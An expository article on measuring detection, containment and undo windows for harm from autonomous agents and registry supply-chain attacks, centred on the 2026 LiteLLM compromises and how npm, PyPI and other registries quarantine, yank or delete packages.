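# Detecting and reversing harm from autonomous software agents

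## The stages of an incident and how they are timed

An autonomous software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a database or an email account, without a person directing each step. Companies let such agents write and install code, run servers, answer mail and pay for things. An agent that makes a mistake, or that an attacker has taken over, can do anything its permissions allow, such as deleting a database, sending customer records to the wrong address or giving out passwords. Someone then has to notice the problem, stop the agent and repair what they can. Noticing often takes minutes or hours, while repair tends to take days, and some damage is permanent.

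Some of the most exact timings of these delays come from an older setting, package registries, which log uploads and downloads. A package registry is a public service from which developers and their tools download packages, or bundles of reusable code; npm serves JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index, serves Python. Most packages rely on others, called dependencies, which the installing tool also fetches, so a developer who asks for one package may unknowingly receive dozens more. This makes registries a good place for a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that people already trust and reaches them through its ordinary distribution. Agents install packages as they work and hold the kinds of keys and passwords that malicious packages search for, so registry incidents and agent incidents overlap.

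### Points and intervals

Five points on an incident's timeline matter here. The first is the harmful act, such as the upload of a malicious package or an agent's deletion of a table. Detection is when the first credible report or alert arrives. Containment is when further harm from the same source stops, because a registry has blocked the package or an operator has revoked the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a computer system). Restoration is complete when the damaged systems and data are back in an acceptable state. The end of the undo window is the last moment at which anyone can still reverse the act. It has no fixed place in this order and may come before detection.

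| Interval | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | The harmful act | Detection |
| Remediation latency | Detection | Completion of both containment and restoration, as far as they are possible |
| Exposure window | The moment a harmful package or permission becomes available | The moment it stops being available |
| Undo window | The action | The last moment at which reversal is possible |
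| Response window | The action | The last moment at which an operator can begin a reversal that will still work |

For a malicious package that anyone can install from the moment of upload, the exposure window is the detection latency plus the time from detection to containment. Remediation latency usually extends well past containment.

The undo window depends on the action and on what the operator set up beforehand. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that nobody can unread an email. A message sent to the wrong person therefore can't be undone once that person has read it. A file deleted from a local disk can be restored only if a backup exists, and only for as long as the backup is kept. The response window can be shorter than the undo window because reversal takes time. Suppose a payment service accepts cancellations for 60 minutes and needs five minutes to process one. The operator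 then has 55 minutes to find the bad payment and start cancelling it. If a monitoring system raises its alert after 50 minutes, a person has five minutes to decide whether to cancel.

### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call many companies' AI models through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated build system. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, the company had not fixed the scanner to a known version and had kept long-lived publishing credentials where the scanner could read them. Both malicious versions collected SSH keys (used to log in to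 remote machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did this when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, while version 1.82.8 did it whenever Python started, including during the installation itself.

The first report came from an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) logs the discovery minute by minute. At 10:58 a plugin in the engineer's code editor installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 as a dependency. By 11:09 about 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop, and the engineer forced it to shut down. The engineer then investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose early diagnosis was a runaway Claude Code session. They found the malicious file at 11:40. The engineer confirmed the finding by downloading a fresh copy into an isolated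 environment, then emailed PyPI at 11:58.

The malware reached this laptop 19 minutes after the first upload and crashed it 11 minutes later. Diagnosis took another 31 minutes, and confirming and reporting took 18. The total of 79 minutes matches the interval from upload to first report, 1h 19m, in PyPI's *Incident Report*. The attackers caused the crash accidentally. Their file ran every time Python started, and it started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on without end. If they had avoided this bug, the engineer would have had nothing to investigate, and somebody else would have had to make the first report, perhaps much later.

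PyPI put the package in quarantine, which makes it uninstallable while keeping it intact, 1h 12m after the first report. The total exposure was 2h 32m (the two parts add up to a minute less, presumably through rounding). In that time users and their tools downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times:

119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 downloads a minute.

PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's normal traffic of 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,490 to 1,980 a minute, and used 1,700 as the normal rate. Dividing 780 by 1,700 gives 46%, and using the ends of the range gives roughly 39% and 52%. PyPI therefore estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was latest.

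The percentage is less certain than the count because it depends on the baseline and assumes that traffic during those two and a half hours on a Tuesday matched the weekly average. *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), by the security company Snyk, put LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, or 2,360 a minute, which would lower the share to a third. Even a third would mean that many installs accepted the newest release. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM had version rules that allowed the malicious releases, but many installs escaped because their owners used lock files, which record the exact versions to install. The 119,000 downloads also do not mean 119,000 victims, since one machine may download a package repeatedly and version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the proxy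 server.

Detection and takedown took about the same amount of time. This was also true of Telnyx, another PyPI package that attackers compromised in the same campaign, where the first report came 1h 45m after upload and quarantine followed 1h 57m later. Two related cases are too few to generalize from, but in both, faster detection alone could have removed only about half of the exposure.

### NIST's names for the stages, and why published figures disagree

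The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used guide to handling such incidents, Special Publication 800-61. Its 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), sorts the work into six functions instead. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response.

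Containment belongs to the Respond function and means preventing an incident from expanding, which is close to the sense used here. Eradication also belongs to Respond and means removing whatever the attacker left behind or used to get in, by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing weaknesses. The Recover function covers returning to normal operation, for example by restoring clean backups, rebuilding systems and changing passwords. Restoration, as defined above, includes both eradication and recovery. None of the six functions marks the end of an undo window, although Nelson and colleagues list recoverability among the factors for deciding which incident to handle first.

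NIST's guide splits the handling of a stolen password between two stages. Disabling the breached account is eradication, which is part of Respond, while changing the password is part of Recover. Two teams could follow the guide, do identical work and report different times to respond because they stopped counting at different points. The usual abbreviation, MTTR, adds to the confusion because people read the R as respond, repair, recover or resolve. The starting point also varies, since a registry may count from the first report it receives, while a victim will want to count from the upload.

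The March case has at least six published or implied durations. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is the source of the shortest and, through its advice to users, the longest.

| Source | Duration | What it runs between |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | First upload to quarantine |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | First upload to quarantine, put at 11:25 UTC |
| PyPI | 1h 12m | First report to quarantine |
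| PyPI | 2h 32m | Upload to quarantine |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | First upload to quarantine, put at about 13:38 UTC |
| LiteLLM | 5h 21m | First upload to 16:00 UTC, the period in which an install may have been malicious |

The figures differ partly because they measure different intervals. PyPI's 1h 12m leaves out detection, and the 5h 21m runs to the time by which, according to Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files. But four of the rows are meant to measure the time from upload to quarantine, and they cannot all be right. The two short ones are almost certainly wrong, because FutureSearch's own log shows the engineer downloading the malicious file from PyPI at 11:58, half an hour after the supposed quarantine. FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads is also too low, because it covers only the 46 minutes before that supposed quarantine. PyPI imposed the quarantine and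 has the logs, so its 2h 32m deserves the most trust. That would put the quarantine at about 13:11. Anyone who based a target on the 40-minute figure would expect registries to respond almost four times faster than PyPI did.

### After the takedown

All six durations end when the package stops being available, or earlier. The quarantine changed very little for anyone who had already installed it, because the attackers had copies of the keys, which would keep working until someone rotated them (replaced them and cancelled the old ones). GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advised everyone who had installed and run the package to assume that their credentials had leaked and to revoke or rotate them. A registry can't do that for them, and its logs don't show when the last stolen key stopped working.

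FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malware also tried to install a program that would remain after the package was removed. LiteLLM rotated its publishing credentials and paused all releases. It published a clean version on March 30, six days after the exposure, which lasted two and a half hours.

LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, shows how long the period after detection can last. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that on May 27 somebody at the company accidentally committed a master key to a public code repository. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It opened an experimental platform for running AI coding agents, which held a GitHub token with the full powers of the organization's owner,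 far more than an agent needs to propose code changes. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to take the token and gained control of every repository the company had on GitHub.

The malicious release followed on October 21 at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff became aware of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23, but the copies in the company's Docker registry, which distributes ready-to-run software images, stayed up until 14:20. Colleagues first had to wake the people with access to the registry. The exposure window was therefore about 1h 43m on PyPI and 2h 40m on the Docker registry.

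The leaked key had a short detection latency but a remediation latency of more than four months, and it had still not been remediated when the attacker arrived. Remediation after the October release was also slow, though it lagged for less time. LiteLLM declared the incident contained on the day it happened, but did not replace the key that signs its software images until October 23. On that date, Wang said that revoking every token for every internal system was still in progress.

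## How quickly malicious packages are found

An accidental crash revealed the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 after 79 minutes. When attackers hijack a popular package like this, by publishing a malicious version under its existing name, somebody usually notices within hours. Packages that attackers create from scratch can take anywhere from minutes to years to find, and nobody knows how many are still undiscovered.

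Few published studies measure detection latency directly, because the time of the first report is seldom public. Most measure the time from upload to removal or to the publication of a security advisory, a notice that names the malicious versions. Both usually come after the first report, so these measurements tend to overstate detection latency.

### Hijacked packages

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of packages. Ten of the attacks were on npm and two on PyPI, and together they produced 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Thirty-six were removed within a day and four more within two and a half days. The removal time of the last one is unknown.

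Only 17 of the removal times are exact. Another 20 are the latest times at which the release could have been removed, and Santos-Grueiro inferred three from other facts. The true median could therefore be below 3.1 hours. The median also covers the whole exposure window, so detection must have come sooner. For LiteLLM and Telnyx, both in the sample, the first report arrived about halfway through the exposure.

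The longest time is short partly because of how the attacks were chosen. Santos-Grueiro included only attacks that used stolen credentials, which leaves out event-stream, an npm package whose maintainer handed it to a volunteer who turned out to be an attacker. This also excludes xz Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux, where the attacker had spent years earning a maintainer's role. Both backdoors lasted for weeks or months.

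Four of the eight times in the table come from *N-Day Hijack* (2023), a case study by the security company JFrog. The chalk and debug figure is from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, and the axios figure is from the timeline in Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). The event-stream figure is the weakest because it comes from a comment by the Hacker News user eranation. The xz Utils figure is the time from February 24, 2024, when the first backdoored version came out, to March 29.

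| Package | Year | Time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | 2018 | More than two months | Release to discovery |
| xz Utils | 2024 | About five weeks | Release to public disclosure |
| node-ipc | 2022 | 8 days | Release to discovery |
| torchtriton (installed with PyTorch) | 2022 | 5 days | Release to discovery |
| colors and faker | 2022 | 2 days | Release to discovery |
| ua-parser-js | 2021 | A few hours | Release to discovery |
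| axios | 2026 | About 3h 20m | Release to removal |
| chalk and debug | 2025 | About 2 hours | Release to removal |

*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had "windows of opportunity" of less than a week. GitHub, which owns npm, cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 but doesn't name the reviewer. It says the malicious versions in four of the incidents (axios, Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit) were gone within hours, but doesn't say how long those in the other 17 lasted.

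These lists agree partly because they contain the same attacks. For example, Santos-Grueiro, JFrog and GitHub all include ua-parser-js. The lists also consist of famous cases, and attacks on little-known packages are unlikely to become famous.

### The GitHub Advisory Database

The GitHub Advisory Database, a public catalogue of security advisories for open-source software, is a larger source. GitHub says it published more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year ending May 2026, or about 18 a day. Studies that use other databases often still rely on it indirectly. *IntelliRadar* (2024), which gathered reports of malicious packages from many sources, traced 85.7% of its npm data to the GitHub database.

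Santos-Grueiro used the database for a census of hijacked npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026. To exclude packages that were malicious from the start, the census included only packages with at least three versions that no advisory listed, all published at least 30 days before the first malicious version. That left 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 packages.

| Time since release | Share of malicious versions with an advisory |
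|---|---|
| 1 day | 76% |
| 7 days | 83% |
| 30 days | 90% |
| 365 days | More than 99% |

After the first day, the curve rises slowly. About 700 versions still had no advisory after a week, and about 400 had none after a month. Some of these had probably been removed by then, because an advisory often comes after the removal.

The percentages also rest on only 33 incidents, even though these produced 4,229 versions across 1,654 packages. Many of the packages were infected by worms, malware that uses each victim's credentials to infect more packages. According to StepSecurity, a security company, the Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 compromised more than 500 npm packages. An outbreak that large adds hundreds of entries with similar latency, so one or two can shift the percentages. In Santos-Grueiro's census, for example, 507 versions lacked a proof of origin that earlier versions of the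 same package had carried. Only 45% of these versions had an advisory within a day, and two outbreaks supplied 70% of the 507.

Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, presented another analysis of the database in October. To find a minimum release age, the time a new version must have been public before a developer installs it, Tassio measured how long malicious npm packages took to be discovered, giving more weight to packages with more downloads. Tassio recommended eight days and found that the wait had little or no downside for developers.

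The talk's abstract gives neither the number of packages nor the share detected by the eighth day, so it is hard to tell why eight days would be better than five or twelve. Santos-Grueiro's census shows no obvious break at eight days. Weighting by downloads may explain the difference, since a malicious version that goes undetected for a month probably has few users and would count for little in Tassio's calculation. An eight-day wait could then prevent most infections while still letting through a fair number of malicious packages.

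### Who notices

Security companies run scanners that download new releases from the registries and look for suspicious code. In the axios attack, the security company Socket flagged the malware about six minutes after publication, according to Heffner's *Patch fast let it bake*. In Datadog Security Labs' timeline, the attacker published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on March 31, 2026, and an axios maintainer began work on a warning more than an hour later, at 01:38. An engineer at StepSecurity posted a public report at 02:19, but the attacker, who controlled another maintainer's GitHub account, deleted it. The attacker also deleted the engineer's second report, but a third, posted at 03:00, stayed up. npm removed the malicious versions at about 03:40.

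The detection latency for axios was six minutes, 77 minutes or almost two hours, depending on whether detection is credited to the scanner, the maintainer or the public report. The definition used here counts the scanner's alert, which gives six minutes. The exposure window still lasted more than three hours, because an alert has no effect until it reaches someone who believes it and can remove the package.

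Registries have good reason not to believe every alert. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Both kinds of package use the same operating system functions, for instance to open a network connection or start another program. A backup tool and a password stealer may both read files and send them to a server, so a package's purpose is often unclear from its code. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 2% of them would produce about 15 false alarms daily.

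A few specialists do much of the reporting. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the registry's security work up to mid-2024, counted 76 people or organizations that had reported malware, three of which had submitted more than 200 reports each. Reports from ordinary users matter more when attackers hijack a widely used package. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, for example.

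Users tend to notice a fault before they suspect an attack. The developer of colors and faker sabotaged them with an infinite loop, which broke programs that depended on them. According to a commenter in a forum thread about Woodruff's post *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, the xz Utils backdoor was discovered because remote logins had become slow. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a LiteLLM infection that began when an AI coding agent updated a project's lock file. The project was an experiment outside the company's monitored systems, and staff noticed the infection only because of an unusual load on the machine. Malware that caused no slowdown or crash would have been much harder for these people to notice.

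### Popular packages and obscure ones

This kind of detection is faster for popular packages because more people run the malicious code. In July 2017 a user called HackTask uploaded 40 malicious packages to npm under names similar to those of popular packages (typosquatting). *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) reports that nobody discovered them for 12 days, by which time an estimated 50 users had downloaded them. LiteLLM's malicious versions were downloaded about 50 times every four seconds. If one download in 10,000 led somebody to investigate, the LiteLLM attack would have prompted an investigation within a quarter of an hour, while HackTask's packages would probably have prompted none in 12 days.

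A hijacked package also has earlier releases to compare it with. The first malicious version of axios had the same source code as its predecessor, and the main change was a new dependency that no axios code used. Datadog Security Labs found further signs in npm's public records. The project's automated build system had published the previous version, but the malicious one came directly from a maintainer's account, and the email address on that account had changed. A newly created malicious package has no earlier version for comparison and no honest maintainer who might notice an unauthorized release, as the developer of ua-parser-js did.

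Many obscure malicious packages are found on their first day, though some survive for years. *IntelliRadar* recorded about 4,500 malicious npm packages and 549 on PyPI on the day of their release. Scanners can catch a crude copy of known malware in minutes, even if nobody installs it.

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait before using new releases rely on others to install malware first and discover it. If nearly everyone had waited, the LiteLLM engineer's laptop would not have crashed on the first day. Scanners and maintainers could still find malware, since neither needs someone to be harmed first. The axios case suggests that they would often be enough for a popular package. If everyone waited, malware that scanners miss would probably do its harm later but also be discovered later.

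### Older estimates

Reported detection times from before about 2021 are far longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) measured the time from upload to public advisory for malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019. The mean was 209 days and the median 67. The longest was 1,216 days, for rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over. The shortest was minus one day, because one package still included an infected version of another npm package, eslint-scope, after the infection was known.

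In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) searched package registries and found 339 malicious packages that nobody had reported. A fifth of them had each been available for more than 400 days and downloaded more than 1,000 times.

By 2024 PyPI was describing a fall "from months-and-days to hours-and-minutes". For each report that led to a removal that year, its chart showed the time from the project's creation to the report and the time from the report to the removal. PyPI left out nights and weekends because it had no round-the-clock team. One response over the July 4 holiday took about 6,000 minutes, or just over four days. Measuring from the project's creation works for packages that were malicious from the beginning, but a hijacked package may have been harmless for years before it was hijacked.

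The following year, PyPI (2025) reported that it had handled 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24. Those percentages measure only the time from report to response, so a package that went unreported for a year could still count as handled within four hours.

Registries and scanners have become faster at finding malicious packages since 2020, but how much faster is uncertain because the studies used different methods. Duan and colleagues searched for and found packages that had escaped notice, while most recent figures include only packages that somebody has already reported.

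### What the data leave out

A package enters an advisory database only after somebody has found it, so figures calculated from the database overstate how quickly malicious packages are found. Suppose attackers publish 120 packages on the same day. Researchers find 76 of them within a day, 14 more within a month and another ten within a year, and nobody ever finds the last 20. A study carried out after a month would include 90 packages and report that 84% were found within a day. A study after a year would include 100 and report 76%, which is still above the true share of 63%.

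Counting only the malicious versions that somebody has found makes detection look faster than it is, especially for recent releases. Santos-Grueiro's census ended on September 27, 2026, so it could include a malicious version published on September 1 only if somebody had found it within 26 days. The figure of more than 99% found within a year has the same weakness, because the total leaves out versions that nobody has found.

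Some of the slow cases involve malware that waits before it acts or acts only on certain targets. The node-ipc code overwrote files only on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses, and was discovered after eight days. The event-stream code targeted one program, the Copay cryptocurrency wallet, and did nothing visible in the many others that included it. Datadog Security Labs warns in *Dependency cooldowns* that malicious code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run during installation, and that attackers may start to delay it on purpose. Some already do, such as the buyer described in Cuttlesoft's *Four supply chain attacks in three weeks is not a coincidence* (2026), who acquired more than 30 plugins for the website software WordPress, added a backdoor and left it dormant for eight months before activating it. The detection latency was at least eight months if measured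 from upload, unless somebody found the backdoor while it was dormant, but it could have been a few days if measured from activation.

Other gaps distort the data in the opposite direction. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) listed 23,730 known malicious packages but obtained the code of only 9,141. Registries delete malicious packages, so the researchers looked for copies on mirrors, which are servers that copy a registry and update later. A package that disappeared within minutes is less likely to have reached a mirror. Studies that need the code therefore tend to overrepresent packages that stayed up for a long time.

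Some publishers remove the evidence by withdrawing their own packages, which npm allows within 72 hours of release. *Risky Business*, by the malware-scanning vendor Xygeni, follows one operator who published nine npm packages in August 2026 and withdrew eight of them. The first four stayed up for 1.5 to 13 hours, and the last four for 17 to 47 minutes. The packages contained a tool for cheating in remote exams, so people who installed it had good reason not to report it. Xygeni also found seven other packages that their publishers had withdrawn after a median of 37.8 minutes. Four of these stole browser passwords and other credentials and appear to come from a single operator, so the seven are not independent examples.

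Xygeni suspects that operators are removing their own malicious packages sooner to stay ahead of faster scanners, though it acknowledges that timing alone can't prove this. A table of exposure windows would make these packages look as if defenders had caught them quickly, and a study based on advisories would probably miss them. Npm's records still show when each package appeared and disappeared, but they no longer contain the code. A harmless package that its author uploaded by mistake and then removed leaves the same record. Xygeni could work out what the nine exam-cheating packages did because the operator had left one of them online.

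## What registries do once a package is reported

A publisher can withdraw a package without anyone's agreement. Otherwise the registry has to act, and its staff must first decide whether to believe the report. Malware stays available for longer if they wait until they are certain, but acting on every report breaks the software of people who did nothing wrong. The choice also depends on the tools they have, because some removals are easy to reverse and others are nearly permanent.

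### How npm removes a package

According to npm's documentation, the security team confirms the report, removes the package, publishes a placeholder under the same name and issues a security advisory. It also decides whether to ban the account that uploaded the package.

People report malware to npm through a form on each package's page, where they list the affected versions and describe what the malware does. GitHub also scans every new version, but said in April 2026 that a person confirms each detection before npm acts on it.

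Removing a package would normally free its name. Other projects would still request that name, so whoever registered it next could send them any code. The placeholder prevents this by occupying the name. Security tools use the advisory to warn people who have already installed the package.

Some malicious packages never get an advisory. GitHub says that hundreds of the npm packages published each day contain malicious code, yet it issued only about 18 npm malware advisories a day in the year to May 2026. Part of the gap may exist because one advisory can cover many versions. But eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes malicious packages that advisories did not cover. Someone who installed a package that was later removed without an advisory may never learn that it was malicious.

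### Quarantine at PyPI

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with malware mainly by deleting the whole project from the database and usually banning anyone from reusing its name. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* calls these removals "pretty much irrevocable". Administrators can reconstruct some of the records, but the work is slow and tricky, and they attempt it only after a catastrophe. PyPI had one full-time security employee at the time and otherwise relied on volunteers, so malware could stay up until somebody had time to review it.

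PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced a "Report project as malware" button for logged-in users, who previously had to send an email. Selected security researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, can also submit reports directly from their own software. An administrator then reviews the report, often at night or on a weekend, and can quarantine the project from a phone. Quarantine, in use since August 2024, lets administrators block a project before deciding what to do with it.

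A quarantined project disappears from the index that installation tools use, and its owner can't change it. After a closer look, an administrator either deletes the project or releases it. In the first few months, PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects, released one and deleted the rest. The released project's owner had hidden what the code did, which breaks PyPI's rules, but fixed the problem when PyPI got in touch.

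Since August 2025, PyPI has also published each project's status in a form that installation tools and mirrors can read (PyPI, 2025). The underlying standard, *Project Status Markers* in the Python Packaging User Guide, forbids an index from offering a quarantined project's files or accepting new ones.

At first PyPI could quarantine only whole projects. This worked for projects that attackers had created to distribute malware, but quarantining a hijacked package also blocked its harmless earlier versions. In 2024, PyPI considered quarantining single releases but put it off because it thought such hijackings were rare.

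By November 2026 PyPI was quarantining individual releases. On November 17 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. PyPI quarantined both, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). Users could go back to the last clean version, 1.26.0, but the project remained open to uploads. StepSecurity, quoted in Markovic's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), found that the attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first. Quarantining the whole project would have stopped that upload but also cut off everyone using the clean versions.

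PyPI still responded quickly. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* estimates that users were exposed for roughly 45 minutes, from 20:35 to about 21:20 UTC, so the first version was available for less than 33 minutes and the second for about 12. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, which averages to about 200 in 45 minutes, and not all of those would have fetched a malicious version.

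### Five ways to withdraw a package

Maintainers have their own tools, most of them meant for mistakes and faulty releases. The table compares these tools with quarantine. A pinned install specifies an exact version, usually because a lock file lists it.

| Action | Who can take it | New installs | Pinned installs | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecating (npm) | Maintainer | Work, with a warning | Work, with a warning | Yes, since nothing has gone |
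| Yanking (PyPI, crates.io) | Maintainer | Skip the version | Usually still work | Yes |
| Unpublishing (npm) | Maintainer, within limits | Fail | Fail | No, and nobody can reuse the version number |
| Quarantining (PyPI) | Administrators | Fail | Fail | Yes, by an administrator |
| Deleting (PyPI) | Maintainer or administrators | Fail | Fail | Only with administrators' help |

None of the five removes a copy that is already on somebody's machine.

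Yanking is designed to treat new and pinned installs differently. Under the Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking*, a person's new attempt to install a yanked file should fail as if the file were gone, but a computer repeating an instruction from before the yank should succeed. PyPI's *Yanking* recommends yanking releases that are broken, incompatible or vulnerable.

Yanking is a poor defense against malware because pinned installs can still fetch a yanked version. If a developer updates a lock file while a malicious version is available, the lock file pins that version, and later builds can keep installing it after the yank. Quarantine makes those builds fail, which is inconvenient but much safer.

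"Yanking" means different things at different registries. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletions on PyPI, notes that RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, uses the word for deletion. NuGet, which serves Microsoft's .NET platform, calls yanking "unlisting". Readers can assume that pinned installs of a yanked Ruby package will fail, but those of a yanked Python package will still work.

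According to comments in the forum thread on *PEP 763*, anyone with the direct link to a file can still download it after it has been deleted from PyPI.

### Why registries restrict removal

Until March 2016, npm let publishers unpublish their packages whenever they liked. That month the messaging company Kik asked for the package name kik, which belonged to the developer Azer Koçulu. npm decided in the company's favor, and Koçulu unpublished kik along with 272 other packages. One of them was left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of text until it reaches a given length. Thousands of projects depended on it, many only through other packages.

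According to npm's account, installs began failing at a rate of hundreds a minute shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on March 22. Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, had published a working replacement. But Westland had to give it a new version number, 1.0.0, and many installs kept failing because a package further up the dependency chain required exactly 0.0.3. npm doesn't normally allow anyone to reuse a version number, so its staff restored the original from a backup, finishing at 4:55 p.m. and ending a disruption that had lasted two and a half hours.

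A week later, npm limited unpublishing to the first 24 hours after release. To remove anything older, publishers had to ask the support team, which would refuse if removal would break other people's installs. npm also began putting placeholders on the names of packages whose versions had all been removed. Some users then published packages that depended on every other package in the registry, so that support would have grounds to refuse every request. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) announced the removal of these packages on March 30.

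npm revised the policy again in January 2020. Under the current rules from npm, publishers can withdraw a new package during its first 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that they can still withdraw it if nothing depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and it has a single owner. Otherwise npm advises them to deprecate it.

Read literally, these rules prevent the maintainer of a popular package from unpublishing a version that an attacker has added, because other packages depend on the package. The maintainer can attach a warning, but users can still install the malicious version until npm's staff remove it. The rules are meant to stop one person from breaking thousands of projects, but they can also prolong users' exposure to malicious code.

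PyPI has no such limit, and Woodruff and Challande list the consequences. In 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to remove its "critical" label, without realizing that this would also delete every earlier release. The deletion broke pytest, a widely used testing tool, until administrators restored the files by hand. In 2024 PySimpleGUI, which had about 25,000 downloads a day, changed its license and deleted nearly all its old releases.

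Woodruff and Challande proposed giving PyPI package owners 72 hours to delete, after which they could only yank. Administrators would still be able to delete malware at any time. Unlike npm's rule, the proposed limit did not consider whether other packages depended on the one being deleted, partly because that would let anyone block a deletion by publishing a dependent package. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 after the discussion showed that Python's formal proposal process was not necessarily the right place to set PyPI's policy. PyPI still warns owners that deletion is permanent unless administrators intervene.

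In 2024, crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, did not let users delete anything. Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*, describes a new option to delete a package in its first 72 hours. Users can delete an older package only if it has a single owner, has had fewer than 500 downloads for each month since publication, and no other package depends on it. Any owner can use the yank command, which deletes no data, according to ManKier's *cargo-yank*, a copy of the command's manual page. The registry's team is small and mostly volunteers, so it can't check every upload and relies on users to report malware.

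Maven Central, a large registry for Java, is stricter. Sonatype runs the registry, and its *Immutability of Published Components* says that the company does not remove or change anything after publication, because users expect to be able to rebuild their projects from exactly the same components. Publishers who find a bug have to release a new version. However, Sonatype's *Producer Terms*, updated in March 2026, allow the company to remove material that harms users. Before that update, Sonatype had blocked and removed three malicious components that it learned of on January 7, 2021, and that had been public since the last week of December (Sonatype, 2021).

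### The 102 packages npm removed by mistake

Registry staff can also cause an outage by removing legitimate packages. On January 6, 2018, a spammer published an npm package with a README (description file) copied from a legitimate package by a user called floatdrop. npm's spam filter detected the match and flagged floatdrop as an associate of the spammer. A staff member accepted the flag without checking further and removed the account and all 102 of its packages, including some that many other projects depended on.

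npm's incident report says that the mistake was clear within 60 seconds, and gives this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since removal |
|---|---|---|
| 18:36 | npm removes the user and packages | – |
| 18:58 | First outside report of failing installs | 22 minutes |
| 19:17 | npm restores the user and starts on the packages | 41 minutes |
| 19:43 | npm posts a public notice | 1h 7m |
| 20:12 | All but 11 packages are back | 1h 36m |
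| 21:58 | The last 11 are back | 3h 22m |

npm wrote that it began restoring the packages "immediately", but its own timeline has the work starting 41 minutes after the removal. The staff could recover the package files fairly easily, but they had no tool for restoring the records that linked users, teams and packages. They had to edit the production database by hand, which npm's own policies forbade.

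The last 11 packages took longest because other people had claimed their names in the meantime. npm held a package's name with a placeholder when it granted a user's request to delete the package, but not when it removed spam. Ten of the replacements were exact copies of the missing code, and the eleventh contained passages from the Bible. An attacker could have claimed the names in the same way and sent malware to every project that installed those packages.

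npm responded by blocking the reuse of any deleted name for 24 hours, apart from exceptions for its staff and the original publisher. It stopped deleting spam by hand outside working hours, except in emergencies, when a second person would have to help with the review. It also planned to show reviewers a package's age and the number of other packages that depended on it, which would have cleared floatdrop at once. Finally, npm promised better recovery tools, on the principle that "restoring data should be as easy as deleting it".

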